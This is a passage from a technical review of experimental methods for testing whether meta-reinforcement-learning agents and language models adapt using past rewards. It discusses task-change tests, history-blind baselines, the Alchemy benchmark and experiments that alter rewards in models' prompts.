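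Wang, Kurth-Nelson, Botvinick and co-authors repeated the idea in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), with a task psychologists had given to people. Each test episode had 200 trials. An arm's chance of winning stayed at 0.25 or 0.75 for the stable half and alternated between 0.2 and 0.8 every 25 trials for the volatile half. The agents had trained on 40,000 episodes in which the arms' chances of winning had either a zero or 20% probability of swapping on each trial, and that probability changed from time to time. Across eight training runs, the network's fitted learning rate was higher in the volatile halves, as people's had been. About 37% of its units tracked the volatility.

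The network had not trained on the test schedule. In the volatile stretches of training, one arm always won and the other always lost, while in the test the arms won with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 and swapped every 25 trials. The network's adjustment therefore carried over to a somewhat different pattern of change. But a fitted learning rate summarises many trials at once, so it doesn't show whether the network shifted gradually after a swap or waited and then switched. Lining up the choices after each swap would have given a recovery curve that showed this.

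The best evidence for a comparison with exact Bayesian inference comes from prediction tasks. In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) trained several kinds of network to predict the next digit in sequences of zeros and ones. The probability of a one jumped to a new value at hidden switching points and stayed constant between them. In one version, a sequence of 256 digits had a 50% chance of a switch at its midpoint. If a switch occurred, each half had the same chance of a switch at its own midpoint, and so on, giving four switches on average. Exact Bayesian predictors exist for this version and one other.

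On 10,000 test sequences, the best training run of nearly every architecture came close to the Bayesian predictor. Only the simplest recurrent network, on the midpoint version, did slightly worse. A predictor that assumes a constant source does badly here. Its estimate, known as the KT estimator, is

(number of ones + ½) / (number of digits + 1)

If 40 of the first 50 digits are ones and only 10 of the next 50 are, a predictor that counts all 100 digits gives 0.5. A version that restarts its count at the switch gives 0.21. After 50 digits from the new source, the predictor that never restarts is still halfway between the old answer and the new one, like the bandit player that assumed fixed arms.

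The networks also learned when changes tended to happen. When every segment had the same length, they predicted the switches with perfect accuracy. When Genewein and colleagues gave an LSTM a sequence of 512 digits with no switch, it reacted as if there had been one. Its predictions worsened most around digit 128, the most likely switching point in its training, and digit 384, a multiple of 128.

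An agent could pass a badly designed task-change test the same way. If the arms always swap at pull 50, it can learn to switch at pull 50 without using its rewards. The swap should come at unpredictable times, and the agent should not switch at the usual moment in unchanged episodes. The prediction results show that networks can learn to discard outdated evidence almost optimally. Because those results involve no actions or rewards, they don't show that reinforcement learning will teach an agent to do the same with evidence from its rewards.

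### A reversal that leaves the best action alone

The 2018 paper also contains a reversal experiment, modelled on a study of monkeys. On each trial, one of two cues indicated whether the agent should respond left or right. A correct response earned a reward of 1 for one cue and 0 for the other, and these values swapped from time to time without warning. After one trial with the swapped values, the network's prediction also changed for the other cue, which had not yet appeared since the swap.

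This is good evidence that rewards updated the network's stored information about the task, but not evidence of reward-conditioning, which concerns actions. The cue determined the correct response whether or not that response would be rewarded, and an invalid response lost a point, so the best action never depended on the reversal. An agent could have tracked every swap without changing how it responded to each cue.

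It is also unclear whether the network's memory carried over across the swaps. The swaps came between episodes of five trials, and Wang and colleagues describe resetting the hidden state at the start of every episode. A reset would erase any trace of the old rule, making each reversal equivalent to a new task. Yet the activity they plot at the start of reversal trials already seems to reflect the old rule.

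Another of their tasks, a version of the two-step task, changed within the episode and did affect the choice. The more rewarding place had a 2.5% chance of swapping on every trial, or about two or three swaps per 100-trial episode. With frozen weights, the network's first moves still depended on both the last reward and the route that had led to it. Their evidence was this pattern and regressions over the last five trials, rather than recovery after individual swaps.

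### MELD's moving targets

All these agents had met changes in training, or may have. *MELD* (Zhao, Nagabandi and colleagues, 2020) presents a robotics method that is supposed to handle changes without special preparation. A simulated running robot with six joints was trained to match a target speed that it could not see. It received camera images and, at each step, a reward equal to minus the gap between its speed and the target, apart from a small term for effort. Episodes lasted 50 steps, or five seconds. An appendix reports that when the target changed twice during an episode, the robot matched each of the three speeds within a few time steps.

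The images don't contain the target, so the robot must have used its rewards, which are unusually informative. A reward of −0.5 at 1 m/s means that the target is either 0.5 or 1.5 m/s, and one more reward at a different speed shows which. The robot could even adapt without estimating the target, by speeding up and then slowing down again if the reward falls. The result supports the claim that the robot conditions on recent rewards, but it doesn't show whether the robot worked out each new task.

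The evidence is also thin because it consists of one plotted example, with no average over episodes, no comparison with a fresh episode and no test of an ordinary recurrent agent on the same changing targets. Zhao and colleagues wrote that MELD applies to such changes "without modification", which suggests that they trained it on fixed targets, but they didn't say so explicitly.

They credited the result to MELD's explicit belief, which it updates at every step. One network takes the previous estimate and the latest image, reward and action, and outputs a probability distribution over a hidden variable z that covers both the robot's physical state and its task. A separate policy network then chooses actions based on this belief. An LSTM is broadly similar, since it also combines its latest inputs with a stored state.

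Even so, MELD's results don't show how ordinary recurrent agents would behave, because MELD is trained differently. Its belief network learns to reconstruct the images and rewards, so it has to represent whatever explains the current reward. Duan's method trains the memory only through its effect on the return. In the same paper's tests on fixed tasks, an agent trained by Duan's method overfitted heavily to its training tasks and did poorly on new ones. It might have failed on the moving targets for that reason alone.

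An explicit belief doesn't guarantee recovery either. MELD's model includes a learned, noisy rule for how z changes from one step to the next, and because z includes the task, the model at least allows the target to change. PEARL, a rival method in the same paper, also computes an explicit belief about the task, but from an unordered batch of experience. If the batch spans a change, PEARL cannot distinguish the old rewards from the new ones. Recovery depends on whether the update lets recent evidence outweigh old evidence, and an LSTM can learn to do that without an explicit belief.

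### Comparing agents trained with and without changes

An experimenter can test whether an agent fails to recover because of its training by training two sets of agents with the same architecture and amount of practice, one on fixed tasks and the other on tasks that change at random times. Both sets are then tested on episodes with and without a change. None of the experiments above includes this comparison. Wang's group had agents of both kinds in 2016 but did not report testing the fixed-task agents on changing bandits, and Genewein and colleagues did not train any of their networks only on constant sources.

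If only the agents trained with task changes recover, the others probably learned to treat the task as fixed. Those fixed-task agents may still use their rewards, and changing the task early in the episode could reveal this. If neither group recovers, even though the rewards reveal the change in time, there is much more reason to doubt that the agents use their rewards, although training may simply have failed.

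Both sets might also recover. In that case, the fixed-task agents are not behaving like ideal observers that assume a fixed world, and a leaky memory is one possible reason. Suppose an LSTM's forget gate, F in the earlier equations, stays at 0.9, so that the network keeps 90% of its running count at each pull. With the 0.8/0.2 arms, the count levels off at an average of 6, however long the episode has lasted. After a swap it averages

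−6 + 12 × 0.9ᵏ

after k pulls, and crosses zero at about the seventh. An ideal observer that had spent 100 pulls on the better arm would need another 100. A recovery time that stops growing with experience would therefore point to forgetting, which helps the agent here only by accident.

In a transformer, old rewards stay in the input until they drop out of the context window. Run and Ding argue that tests on new tasks or longer prompts can't show whether a model disregards these rewards once they are out of date, and they call for curves that track how performance recovers after a change. They add that old evidence can become useful again if an earlier task returns. An experimenter could swap the arms, wait until the agent has settled on the newly better arm, and swap them back. Faster recovery the second time would suggest that the agent kept a record of the first task, provided that it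 was equally confident before both swaps.

*RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, trained further by reinforcement learning, can adapt to changes such as the loss of a limb. Losing a limb changes the dynamics, so a model could adapt by observing how its body moves. Changing which actions are rewarded, while keeping the body and observations the same, would show whether it can also adapt through its rewards.

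## How does the agent compare with one that cannot use its history?

A history-blind baseline is a policy that cannot use earlier steps of the episode. Comparing its score with the agent's is a simpler test than resets, transplants or task changes, which all interfere with the agent or its task mid-episode. If the baseline scores just as well, the agent's score is no evidence that it adapts. If the agent scores higher, its use of history is the obvious explanation, provided that the baseline has no access to earlier steps and plays as well as a policy can without them.

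### Four baselines

| Baseline | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| Memoryless policy trained from scratch | How much history is worth in this task |
| Trained agent with its memory disabled | How much this particular agent relies on its memory |
| Hand-written heuristic | Whether the agent beats a simple rule that needs no history |
| Fixed action sequence | Whether the agent gains anything from observing its environment |

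Training a policy without memory and disabling a trained agent's memory can give opposite results. When the physics was fixed, a policy without memory turned a block with OpenAI's robot hand as well as one with an LSTM did, so history gave no advantage. Disabling the LSTM's memory might still have made that policy drop the block, either because it had come to rely on motion estimates or because its hidden state was now outside the distribution seen in training (see "What does resetting, shuffling or replacing the hidden state show?").

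Training a memoryless policy from scratch avoids both problems, but a poorly trained baseline makes history look more valuable than it is. The experimenter should therefore train and tune the baseline as much as the agent.

A heuristic needs no training, and we know exactly what it does. It is rarely the best policy available without history, though, so an agent may beat it just by making better use of what is in view. A fixed action sequence is a weaker opponent still, because it ignores even the current observation. Agent F, which always pulls left, is an example. An agent that barely beats the best fixed sequence has shown very little. (For language models, the usual baseline is an empty prompt, which comes under "What happens when only the rewards are altered?".)

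### How history leaks into a baseline

The previous action and reward, which can hide the effect of a reset, can also leak history into a baseline. These are the best possible scores over ten pulls in the two-armed task that R plays:

| Policy | No lamp | Lamp at first step only | Lamp always lit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed action sequence | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Memoryless, sees only the current observation | 5 | 5.5 | 10 |
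| Memoryless, also receives its previous action | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Memoryless, also receives its previous action and reward | 9.5 | 10 | 10 |
| Full history | 9.5 | 10 | 10 |

Without a lamp, an agent that can use its history scores 4.5 points more than a baseline that cannot. The measured difference is zero if the experimenter leaves the previous action and reward in the baseline's input. With a lamp at the first step, leaving in the previous action alone is enough to hide the value of memory.

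In noisier tasks, the previous action and reward reveal only part of the useful history. When two arms give a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 and 0.25, random choice averages 5 over ten pulls and an ideal observer about 6.65. A memoryless policy that repeats its previous action after a win and switches after a loss averages about 6.13, which is about two thirds of the ideal observer's gain over random choice. Running the memoryless baseline with and without the previous action and reward as inputs separates the value of the latest outcome from the value of a longer memory.

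The environment can also serve as a memory, as it did for the agent that walked along one wall of a corridor to preserve a cue. *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents* (Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues, 2019) describes a subtler case. Agents looked at a simulated screen and had to reproduce a time interval. A "Ready" signal flashed, followed by a "Set" signal between 167 and 1,667 milliseconds later. The agent then had to wait for the same length of time before moving its gaze to a target.

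An agent with an LSTM did this almost perfectly. A feedforward agent, which has no internal memory, also learned the task, though more slowly and less accurately. It could not store how long ago the first signal had appeared, so it used its gaze to track the time. After the first signal, it moved its gaze along a particular path, so where it was looking at the second signal depended on the length of the interval. It then moved its gaze along another path to the target. Deverett and colleagues called this "autostigmergy", after stigmergy, in which animals coordinate through changes to their shared surroundings.

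The feedforward agent's intervals were biased towards the average, and it did worse than the LSTM agent on intervals absent from its training. A comparison between the two would still show a gap but would understate how much history helps. To check whether the feedforward agent is getting information about history through its gaze, an experimenter could shift the gaze at random moments.

Deverett and colleagues also trained an agent whose LSTM kept its random starting weights, and it learned as well as the ordinary LSTM agent. Leaving the recurrent weights untrained therefore does not make an agent history-blind, because the other layers can learn to use whatever information the random network retains.

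### Alchemy

Some of the DeepMind researchers behind the 2016 bandit experiments later built a video game for testing adaptation, with several reference players for comparison. *Alchemy* (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021) describes a table with a cauldron, three stones and twelve potions. Each potion works once, and dipping a stone in it may change the stone's size, colour or shape, and with them its value, which is −3, −1, 1 or 15 points. A marker on the stone shows this value, but the player earns it only by dropping the stone into the cauldron.

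The potions' effects depend on a hidden "chemistry", which stays the same throughout an episode of ten attempts. Each attempt lasts a minute and starts with new stones and potions, so nothing on the table carries information from one attempt to the next. Within an attempt, however, a stone's appearance reflects the potions already used on it.

Each episode has a new chemistry, one of 167,424 that all share some rules. The eight possible stone appearances form the corners of a cube, and potions of one colour all move stones in the same direction along its edges. Red and green potions always have opposite effects, as do yellow and orange, and pink and turquoise. Some chemistries lack certain edges, so a potion that works on one stone may do nothing to another. An agent can learn these rules in its weights over many episodes, but it has to work out the current chemistry as it plays.

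The team tested IMPALA, which has an LSTM, and V-MPO, which has a transformer. Neither agent scored above zero without first training on a single chemistry with extra rewards. After about 4.4 million episodes of training, the team froze the weights and ran 1,000 test episodes.

They also wrote three reference players:

- The random heuristic picks a stone at random and applies random potions until the stone is worth 15, then drops it into the cauldron and picks another. It reads the current value marker but remembers nothing.
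- The ideal observer keeps track of every chemistry that fits what has happened so far. It searches through all actions and outcomes for the best expected score by the end of the current attempt.
- The oracle knows the chemistry from the start and searches for the best actions.

To put the scores on a common scale, we can calculate the share of the available gain that an agent achieves, or its normalised gain:

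normalised gain = [J(agent) − J(blind)] / [J(ideal) − J(blind)]

Here J is the average score per episode, and the random heuristic is the blind player. A policy gets 0% if it does no better than the heuristic and 100% if it matches the ideal observer.

| Player | Score | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 140.2 | −4% |
| Random heuristic | 145.7 | 0% |
| V-MPO | 156.2 | 8% |
| Ideal observer | 284.4 | 100% |
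| Oracle | 288.5 | 103% |

V-MPO's figure is (156.2 − 145.7) / (284.4 − 145.7), or 10.5 out of 138.7. The standard error is 1.6 for V-MPO's score and 1.5 for the heuristic's. If the errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of √(1.6² + 1.5²), about 2.2, so V-MPO's lead is nearly five standard errors, and luck in the test episodes is very unlikely to explain it. But the lead is only 8% of what was available, and more test episodes would make the estimate more precise without making the lead larger. Reporting only that the agent beat a history-blind baseline with p < 0.001 would be accurate but badly misleading. These standard errors don't cover differences between training runs.

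The choice of ceiling makes little difference here. The ideal observer plans only to the end of the current attempt, so a player that planned for the whole episode might do slightly better, but that player could not beat the oracle. Using the oracle's score as the ceiling would lower V-MPO's share only from 7.6% to 7.4%.

The choice of floor matters more, because the random heuristic is not the best possible player without history. It chooses stones at random, even though the markers show that some are closer to 15 points than others. A stone worth 1 may need only one potion, while a stone worth −3 needs at least three. A player without history that started with the most promising stones might beat the heuristic, so V-MPO's 10.5 points may not come from its history at all.

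### Finding out why the agents failed

The team looked for other signs of learning in V-MPO's behaviour. The ideal observer used fewer potions in the tenth attempt than in the first, because by then it no longer needed to experiment. V-MPO used more potions than the ideal observer in the first attempt, and did not use fewer by the tenth.

An agent might fail to learn the chemistry because it never tries the informative potions. To check this, Wang and colleagues used V-MPO's actions and their results to count how many chemistries an ideal observer would still have considered possible. They found that the actions had effectively revealed the chemistry, so V-MPO was failing to use evidence it already had. They could not have learned this from its score alone.

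V-MPO's choices were also compared with those of two artificial players. Both players updated a belief about the chemistry, but only one was given the information that potions come in opposite pairs. The choices of V-MPO and the random heuristic fitted the player without this information better, while the ideal observer's choices fitted the player that had it better.

The cause could still have been the difficulty of seeing and moving in a 3D world. To test this, the team made a symbolic version in which the agent receives a list of the stones' and potions' features and outputs its next move directly. V-MPO trained on this version scored 155.4, so removing the visual and physical difficulties did not help.

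Next, they trained V-MPO with extra information. In the symbolic game, an agent given the full chemistry scored close to the ideal observer. An agent given the ideal observer's current belief scored slightly lower, but far higher than one without extra information, and it used fewer potions as the episode went on. Planning was therefore not the main obstacle, at least once the chemistry was known. In the 3D game, the same information helped much less unless the agent also received the symbolic list of features, which made no difference by itself.

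These high scores aren't evidence that the network adapts on its own. An agent given the chemistry doesn't have to infer it, so a memoryless network could play well too. An agent given the belief state does change its behaviour as evidence comes in, but the ideal observer has done the inference for it.

The most revealing change was to add auxiliary tasks to the training. The network also had to predict how many stones had each visible feature and how many potions of each colour remained, all of which was already in view. With these tasks, the agent's score in the symbolic game approached the ideal observer's without any extra information at test time, and its potion use fell from the first attempt to the last. Predicting the chemistry itself helped less, perhaps because this is about as hard as playing well.

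So V-MPO could learn symbolic Alchemy. Its original score reflected a training failure, which better practice at representing the visible objects largely fixed.

Even the successful agent may not have conditioned on past rewards. V-MPO received its previous reward as an input, but an agent can work out the chemistry from observations alone, because a potion's effect is visible in the stone and its value marker. The reward arrives only once the stone is in the cauldron. Later researchers have used Alchemy in this way. *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure* (2025) trained a transformer on the stones' transitions, treating reward as one more feature of a stone. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) used a variant in which the agent picks any stone and potion and observes the stone that results. A large gap over a history-blind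 baseline in Alchemy would therefore show that an agent uses its history, but not which part of it.

### Later results on Alchemy

In *How to Learn and Represent Abstractions*, AlKhamissi, Srinivasan and colleagues (2021) used a single graphics card to train an agent that came close to the ideal observer on the symbolic game. The agent combined an LSTM with a separate episodic memory, which recorded the potion used at each step and the stone before and after. The researchers also had the agent choose potions by colour. In the original game it chooses them by position, so the same action may mean a pink potion in one attempt and an orange one in the next.

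They then ran the trained agents with the episodic memory left empty:

| Version of the game | Normal score | Episodic memory left empty |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, actions and memory all simplified | 272.9 | 168.9 |
| Original inputs, simplified actions and memory | 243.8 | 171.6 |
| Original inputs and actions, simplified memory | 156.3 | 156.7 |
| Everything original | 158.9 | 153.4 |

The best agent achieved 92% of the gain available between the heuristic's reported score of 146.1 and the ideal observer's 284.4. Like the ideal observer, it experimented in the first attempt and mostly improved stones in the last. Emptying its episodic memory lowered its score by 104 points to 168.9, so it relied heavily on what it had stored there. Some of this loss may come from disrupting the agent, because its memory is normally empty only at the start of an episode. The LSTM also kept running, so 168.9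 is not the score of a history-blind agent.

With the original actions, emptying the episodic memory made almost no difference, yet this agent beat the heuristic by about ten points, nearly the same lead as V-MPO's. A lead of that size evidently doesn't require a working episodic memory, which is another reason to doubt that V-MPO's lead came from knowing the chemistry. The LSTM may still have contributed. Training a memoryless network from scratch would test this.

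An agent can also score below a history-blind baseline despite having good knowledge of the task. In *A model-based approach to meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Pinon, Delvenne and Jungers (2022) trained a transformer on a million episodes of random play to predict what would happen next in symbolic Alchemy, then used its predictions to search possible futures and choose actions. With 100 search steps per move, the agent scored 79.3, far below the random heuristic. With 10,000, it scored 251.5, or 76% of the available gain. The same model processed the history in both cases, and only the amount of planning differed.

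Sawyer, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments*, tested language models, including Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on a text version of Alchemy without training them on it. Some models beat a "memoryless heuristic", a player that never remembers anything. But the models struggled to improve from one attempt to the next unless the prompt told them to summarise their observations at regular intervals. A model could beat the heuristic without improving across attempts if it remembered what each potion did during an attempt but forgot it before the next.

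Sawyer and colleagues add that the 2021 reinforcement learning agents could not beat the memoryless heuristic. If they mean the random heuristic, V-MPO did beat it, by those 10.5 points. That gap is statistically clear but small, so two careful readers could describe it differently, one as a success and the other as a failure.

### No gap because the task is visible

An agent that only matches a good history-blind baseline has not necessarily failed. If the agent can see which task it faces throughout the episode, as with the lamp that stays lit, its history adds no useful information.

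A task can also be visible during training and hidden afterwards. Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, studied this problem in supervised learning, where a model receives a few labelled examples of a new task and must then label further cases. If the model can recognise each training task from the case it has to label, it can learn every task in its weights and ignore the examples. Yin and colleagues call this the memorization problem. In its complete form, the examples D carry no information about the model's prediction ŷ once we know the input x and the weights θ:

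I(ŷ; D | x, θ) = 0

This is the supervised counterpart of a policy that doesn't depend on its history.

In one experiment, a model had to predict how far an object in a picture was turned from its standard position, using examples that showed that position. But with only 50 training objects, a network could learn to recognise each object and memorise its standard position instead of using the examples. This did not help with 15 new objects. A conditional neural process, which resembles a recurrent agent in that it summarises the examples in its activations without changing its weights, had a mean squared error of 8.48 on the new objects. Penalising the network for storing information in its weights pushed it to use the examples and reduced the error to 2.89.

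Ordinary training can favour models that memorise. In the same experiment, these models reached a lower training error than models that used the examples. The usual remedy is to make the tasks "mutually exclusive", so that no single model can solve all of them without using the examples. In image classification, experimenters do this by shuffling the class labels for each task. When Yin and colleagues stopped shuffling, a standard method correctly classified only 7.8% of new handwritten characters from one example each (chance was 5%). With their penalty, accuracy rose to 83.3%.

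They used a history-blind measurement to diagnose the problem. The model's accuracy on the training tasks was already high before it had adapted to any examples, but its accuracy on new tasks stayed low even after it adapted. A reinforcement learning agent that recognises its training mazes by their wallpaper could fail in the same way. It would score the same as a memoryless policy in those mazes, and the experimenter would discover the failure only in mazes with unfamiliar wallpaper.

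### No gap because adapting does not pay

Sometimes the task is hidden and its parameters matter, but the agent would lose more reward finding them out than it could gain from knowing them. Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, worked out when this happens in a bandit with a safe arm and a risky one. The safe arm always gives a reward of 0. The risky arm's mean reward μ is drawn at the start of each episode from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation σₚ, and each pull adds noise with standard deviation σₗ. An episode lasts T pulls, which they call the agent's lifetime.

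Suppose the agent tests the risky arm n times and then commits to whichever arm looks better. Its expected total is

−n + E[(T − n) × μ × P(μ̂ > 0)]

where μ̂ is its estimate of μ after the test. Each test pull costs 1 on average. For the remaining T − n pulls, the agent earns μ per pull if its estimate is positive and 0 if it isn't. If this total is negative for every n above zero, the best policy never touches the risky arm.

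With σₚ = 1 and no noise, a single pull reveals μ. Knowing it is then worth an average of 0.083 for each remaining pull. In an episode of ten pulls, the agent would gain 9 × 0.083, about 0.75, at a cost of 1. The risky arm is actually better in 16% of episodes, but the agent should never find out. The same calculation gives the shortest episode in which a test pays:

| Spread between episodes, σₚ | Noise in each payment, σₗ | Shortest worthwhile episode |
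|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 14 pulls |
| 1 | 1 | 41 pulls |
| 0.5 | 0 | 237 pulls |

Noise makes learning slower, and a smaller spread makes it less likely that the risky arm is worth finding.

Lange and Sprekeler then trained LSTM agents that received their previous action, previous reward and the time. Across a grid of values for σₚ and σₗ, the agents learned to explore at roughly the values where the theory predicted they would. At other values they always pulled the safe arm, even in episodes where the risky one was better. In an agent trained under conditions that favoured learning, the hidden state settled in one of two places, depending on which arm was better, while in an agent trained where learning wasn't worthwhile, it settled in the same place either way.

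When exploring was only slightly better than not exploring, the result depended on the training run. Of 1,000 networks trained under these conditions, some never tried the risky arm, while others explored and learned. Averaging all 1,000 would have suggested a moderate level of exploration that was typical of neither group, so experimenters should compare each run with the baseline separately.

They found the same dependence on lifetime in a small grid world with three invisible goals. The lowest reward was always in the same place, while the medium and high rewards moved between episodes, with 5 and 11 possible locations respectively. Agents trained on short episodes walked straight to the low reward every time. As training episodes got longer, agents searched first for the medium reward and eventually for the high one. Agents trained on short episodes also did worse when tested on long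 ones, because they had never learned to search. Testing whether adaptation could increase reward in longer episodes therefore requires training new agents on them, not just lengthening the episode at test time.

### Telling the explanations apart

To find out why there is no gap, the experimenter needs two more scores, an ideal observer's and an oracle's.

| Task | Best score without history | Ideal observer | Oracle | Why an agent might show little or no gap |
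|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two arms, lamp always lit | 10 | 10 | 10 | The task is visible |
| Safe and risky arms, σₚ = 1, no noise, ten pulls | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | Adapting does not pay |
| Alchemy | At least 146 | 284 | 288 | Training failed |

When all three scores are equal, knowing the task parameters gives no advantage over seeing only the current observation. The observation may reveal the task, or one policy may suit every version of it. The experimenter can distinguish these cases by removing the suspected cue and retraining the memoryless policy, whose score should fall only if it had been using the cue. The experimenter should also repeat the comparison on new tasks, in case the agent has memorised the training ones.

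When the oracle scores higher than the best history-blind policy but the ideal observer doesn't, the information would help an agent that was given it, but gathering it loses at least as much reward as using it gains. The normalised gain is then meaningless, because the available gain in its denominator is zero. When the ideal observer clearly beats the best history-blind policy and the agent doesn't, the agent has missed an available gain.

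In many tasks nobody can compute an ideal observer. An oracle is easier to approximate, by training an agent that receives the task parameters as inputs. The experimenter can replace the ideal observer with the best agent that any training method produces without those inputs. If that agent beats a well-trained memoryless policy, history must be worth at least the difference in score. If it doesn't, history may still be valuable, because a better training method might produce an agent that uses it. In Alchemy, V-MPO's original score could not have shown that memory was valuable, but its score after auxiliary training did.

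## What happens when only the rewards are altered?

A reward intervention alters only the reward values that an agent receives, to test whether the agent uses past rewards. A history-blind baseline can't show which part of its past the agent uses.

### Removing, zeroing, randomising and flipping

| Intervention | What the agent receives | Information left | What could mislead the experimenter |
|---|---|---|---|
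| Remove | No reward | None | The agent may never have seen an input without one |
| Set to zero | r′ = 0 | None | Zero may mean "failure" |
| Randomise | r′ drawn from the usual range | None | The rewards may contradict each other |
| Flip | r′ = r_max + r_min − r | All of it | The agent may notice the flip and undo it |

Flipping the rewards gives the strongest evidence when it works, because an agent that follows flipped rewards scores below chance, as R's results in the two-armed task showed. Random rewards and zero rewards both leave R's score at 5.

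When flipping the rewards has no effect, the result is harder to interpret, because a flipped reward carries as much information as a true one. A language model that sees a correct program labelled worthless and an obviously broken one labelled perfect could work out that the labels are reversed and use them anyway, so an unchanged score would not show that it had ignored them. Random rewards avoid this problem.

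The meaning of a zero reward depends on the task. In a maze that gives 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, a history full of zeros is normal for an agent that has not found the goal. If rewards range from 1 to 10, a zero is a value the agent never saw in training.

A thorough study tests the chosen intervention in two ways. It holds the rest of the history fixed to isolate the effect of the rewards, and it lets the agent keep playing to measure how much false rewards hurt its performance.

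### Editing an agent's past

Most of the recent evidence comes from transformers, whose memory is their context. The context may be the text of earlier attempts or a list of transitions, each giving a state, an action, the next state and a reward. The experimenter can change a reward in the context long after the agent received it, and the transformer will process the new value the next time it acts.

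A recurrent agent has already mixed its past rewards into its hidden state, so there is no separate number to edit. Instead, the experimenter can record an episode and run the network through it again from the start, with the same observations and actions but different rewards:

h′(t+1) = f(h′(t), o′(t))

Here o′(t) differs from o(t) only in its reward. Comparing the action probabilities at the end of the two runs therefore tests for reward-conditioning exactly as it is defined.

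The method carries over from transformers to recurrent agents, but the size of the effect may not. A transformer can look back at an earlier reward when it becomes relevant, while a recurrent network can use that reward only if it stored the information at the time. Differences in training matter even more than architecture. General-purpose language models weren't trained, as Wang's agents were, to use their rewards, so a weak effect in them is little reason to expect one in an LSTM trained on bandits.

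### Language models with false rewards

Kwon and colleagues first tested the version in which the history is free to change. Qwen-3.5-9B, a fairly small open model, made 50 attempts at each of 40 problems from two programming benchmarks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, where the reward was the share of tests that the program passed. It also made ten attempts at each of 40 tasks in ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments. In four conditions, the prompt contained up to ten of the model's earlier attempts, with rewards that were true, flipped, random or missing. In a fifth condition, the prompt contained no earlier attempts.

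All four conditions with earlier attempts clearly beat the empty prompt, and their curves lay close together. Flipped rewards did slightly worse than true ones on the programming problems. These are the differences in final score:

| Benchmark | True minus random (95% interval) | True minus missing (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 0.005 (−0.064 to 0.075) | 0.037 (−0.056 to 0.130) |
| MBPP+ | 0.028 (−0.042 to 0.098) | 0.014 (−0.064 to 0.091) |
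| ScienceWorld | −0.76 (−9.40 to 7.86) | 1.96 (−6.73 to 10.64) |

The programming scores run from 0 to 1, and the ScienceWorld scores spanned about 80 points. Every interval includes zero, but some include effects large enough to matter. On HumanEval+, for example, the data are compatible with true rewards adding 13 percentage points to the share of tests passed. Kwon and colleagues therefore claim only that they could not distinguish the conditions, not that the effect is zero.

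Flipping the rewards in ScienceWorld noticeably lowered the score when they were given as four labels, from "failure" to "success", but not when they were given as numbers. The model's insensitivity to altered rewards may therefore come partly from how poorly it uses bare numbers.

### How much can 14 out of 360 show?

Kwon and colleagues ran their fixed-history control with six models on 60 programming problems. They sorted the 360 pairs of problem and model into three groups:

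- In 213 pairs, the attempts with true rewards brought no improvement over an empty prompt.
- In 133, they brought an improvement, but random or flipped rewards did at least as well. Kwon and colleagues call these reward-agnostic.
- The other 14 are the reward-sensitive pairs, in which true rewards beat every alternative.

The first group has no improvement for the rewards to explain, so the relevant share is 14 out of 147. That is still small, and smaller than chance alone would produce. If the reward labels made no difference and no two conditions tied, true rewards would beat both random and flipped ones by chance in at least a third of the 147 pairs, or 49.

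The count could fall to 14 only if ties were common or true rewards made results worse. Ties are the more likely explanation, since several conditions can pass every test on an easy problem, and the classification counts a tie as reward-agnostic. But a model that already passes every test with random labels can't score higher with true ones, even if it can use them. The 133 pairs therefore don't show that the models ignored their rewards, and some of the 14 may be due to chance. Average scores on the problems with room for improvement would be more informative than the count.

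In the earlier experiment, where the history could change, the same categories split differently, with reward-sensitive cases making up about half of the improvements on MBPP+. That share is not far above what chance could produce, so it isn't good evidence that reward matters either, but it shows how much the split depends on the experiment's design.

GPT-5-mini improved on 39 of its 60 problems and Llama-3.1-8B on 10, but each had only two reward-sensitive cases.

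### Repeating old attempts

A more sensitive test measured how often Qwen-3.5-9B reproduced a particular earlier attempt. Kwon and colleagues put ten attempts at a problem in the prompt, generated 500 new programs per condition, and counted those that matched the best or the worst of the ten:

| Prompt | Matched the worst attempt | Matched the best attempt |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier attempts | 0.7% | 1.1% |
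| Attempts without rewards | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Attempts with true rewards | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| That attempt's reward flipped | 3.0% | 1.6% |

Every figure changed in the direction we would expect from an agent that learns from rewards. True rewards made the model copy its best attempt more often and its worst attempt less often, and flipping the reward reversed both changes.

Kwon and colleagues put the reward's effect at no more than about 14% of the effect of showing the attempt. This figure is based on log-probabilities for the worst attempt and compares a flipped reward with a missing one. If we compare a flipped reward with a true one, the difference rises from 0.058 to 0.114, or 27% of the effect of showing the attempt. The reward had an even larger relative effect in one case in the table. Showing the best attempt without a reward raised its rate by 0.7 percentage points, and adding the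 true reward raised it by another 1.2. But these rates are small, and an appendix gives 2.4% instead of 1.6% for the best attempt with its reward flipped, so we shouldn't rely much on the exact ratio.

Moving the best attempt to the end of the list, with its reward unchanged, had a much larger effect, and its copy rate rose from 3.0% to 13.2%. Setting all ten rewards to zero lowered the share of new programs that matched any of the ten attempts only from 30.5% to about 27%. An explicit instruction to try something different left that share at about 30%.

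The model didn't seem to rely much on the details of the attempts either. On MBPP+, its average score was 0.243 when the middle lines of each program in the prompt were shuffled, and 0.245 when the programs were intact. An agent that used its rewards to work out which steps had helped should have done worse with the steps out of order.

So most of the improvement came from having relevant attempts in the context. Kwon and colleagues limit this conclusion to raw attempts with rewards attached. They did not test models trained specifically to adapt using rewards in their context, or any model with more than 100 billion parameters.

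### Why zero rewards did harm elsewhere

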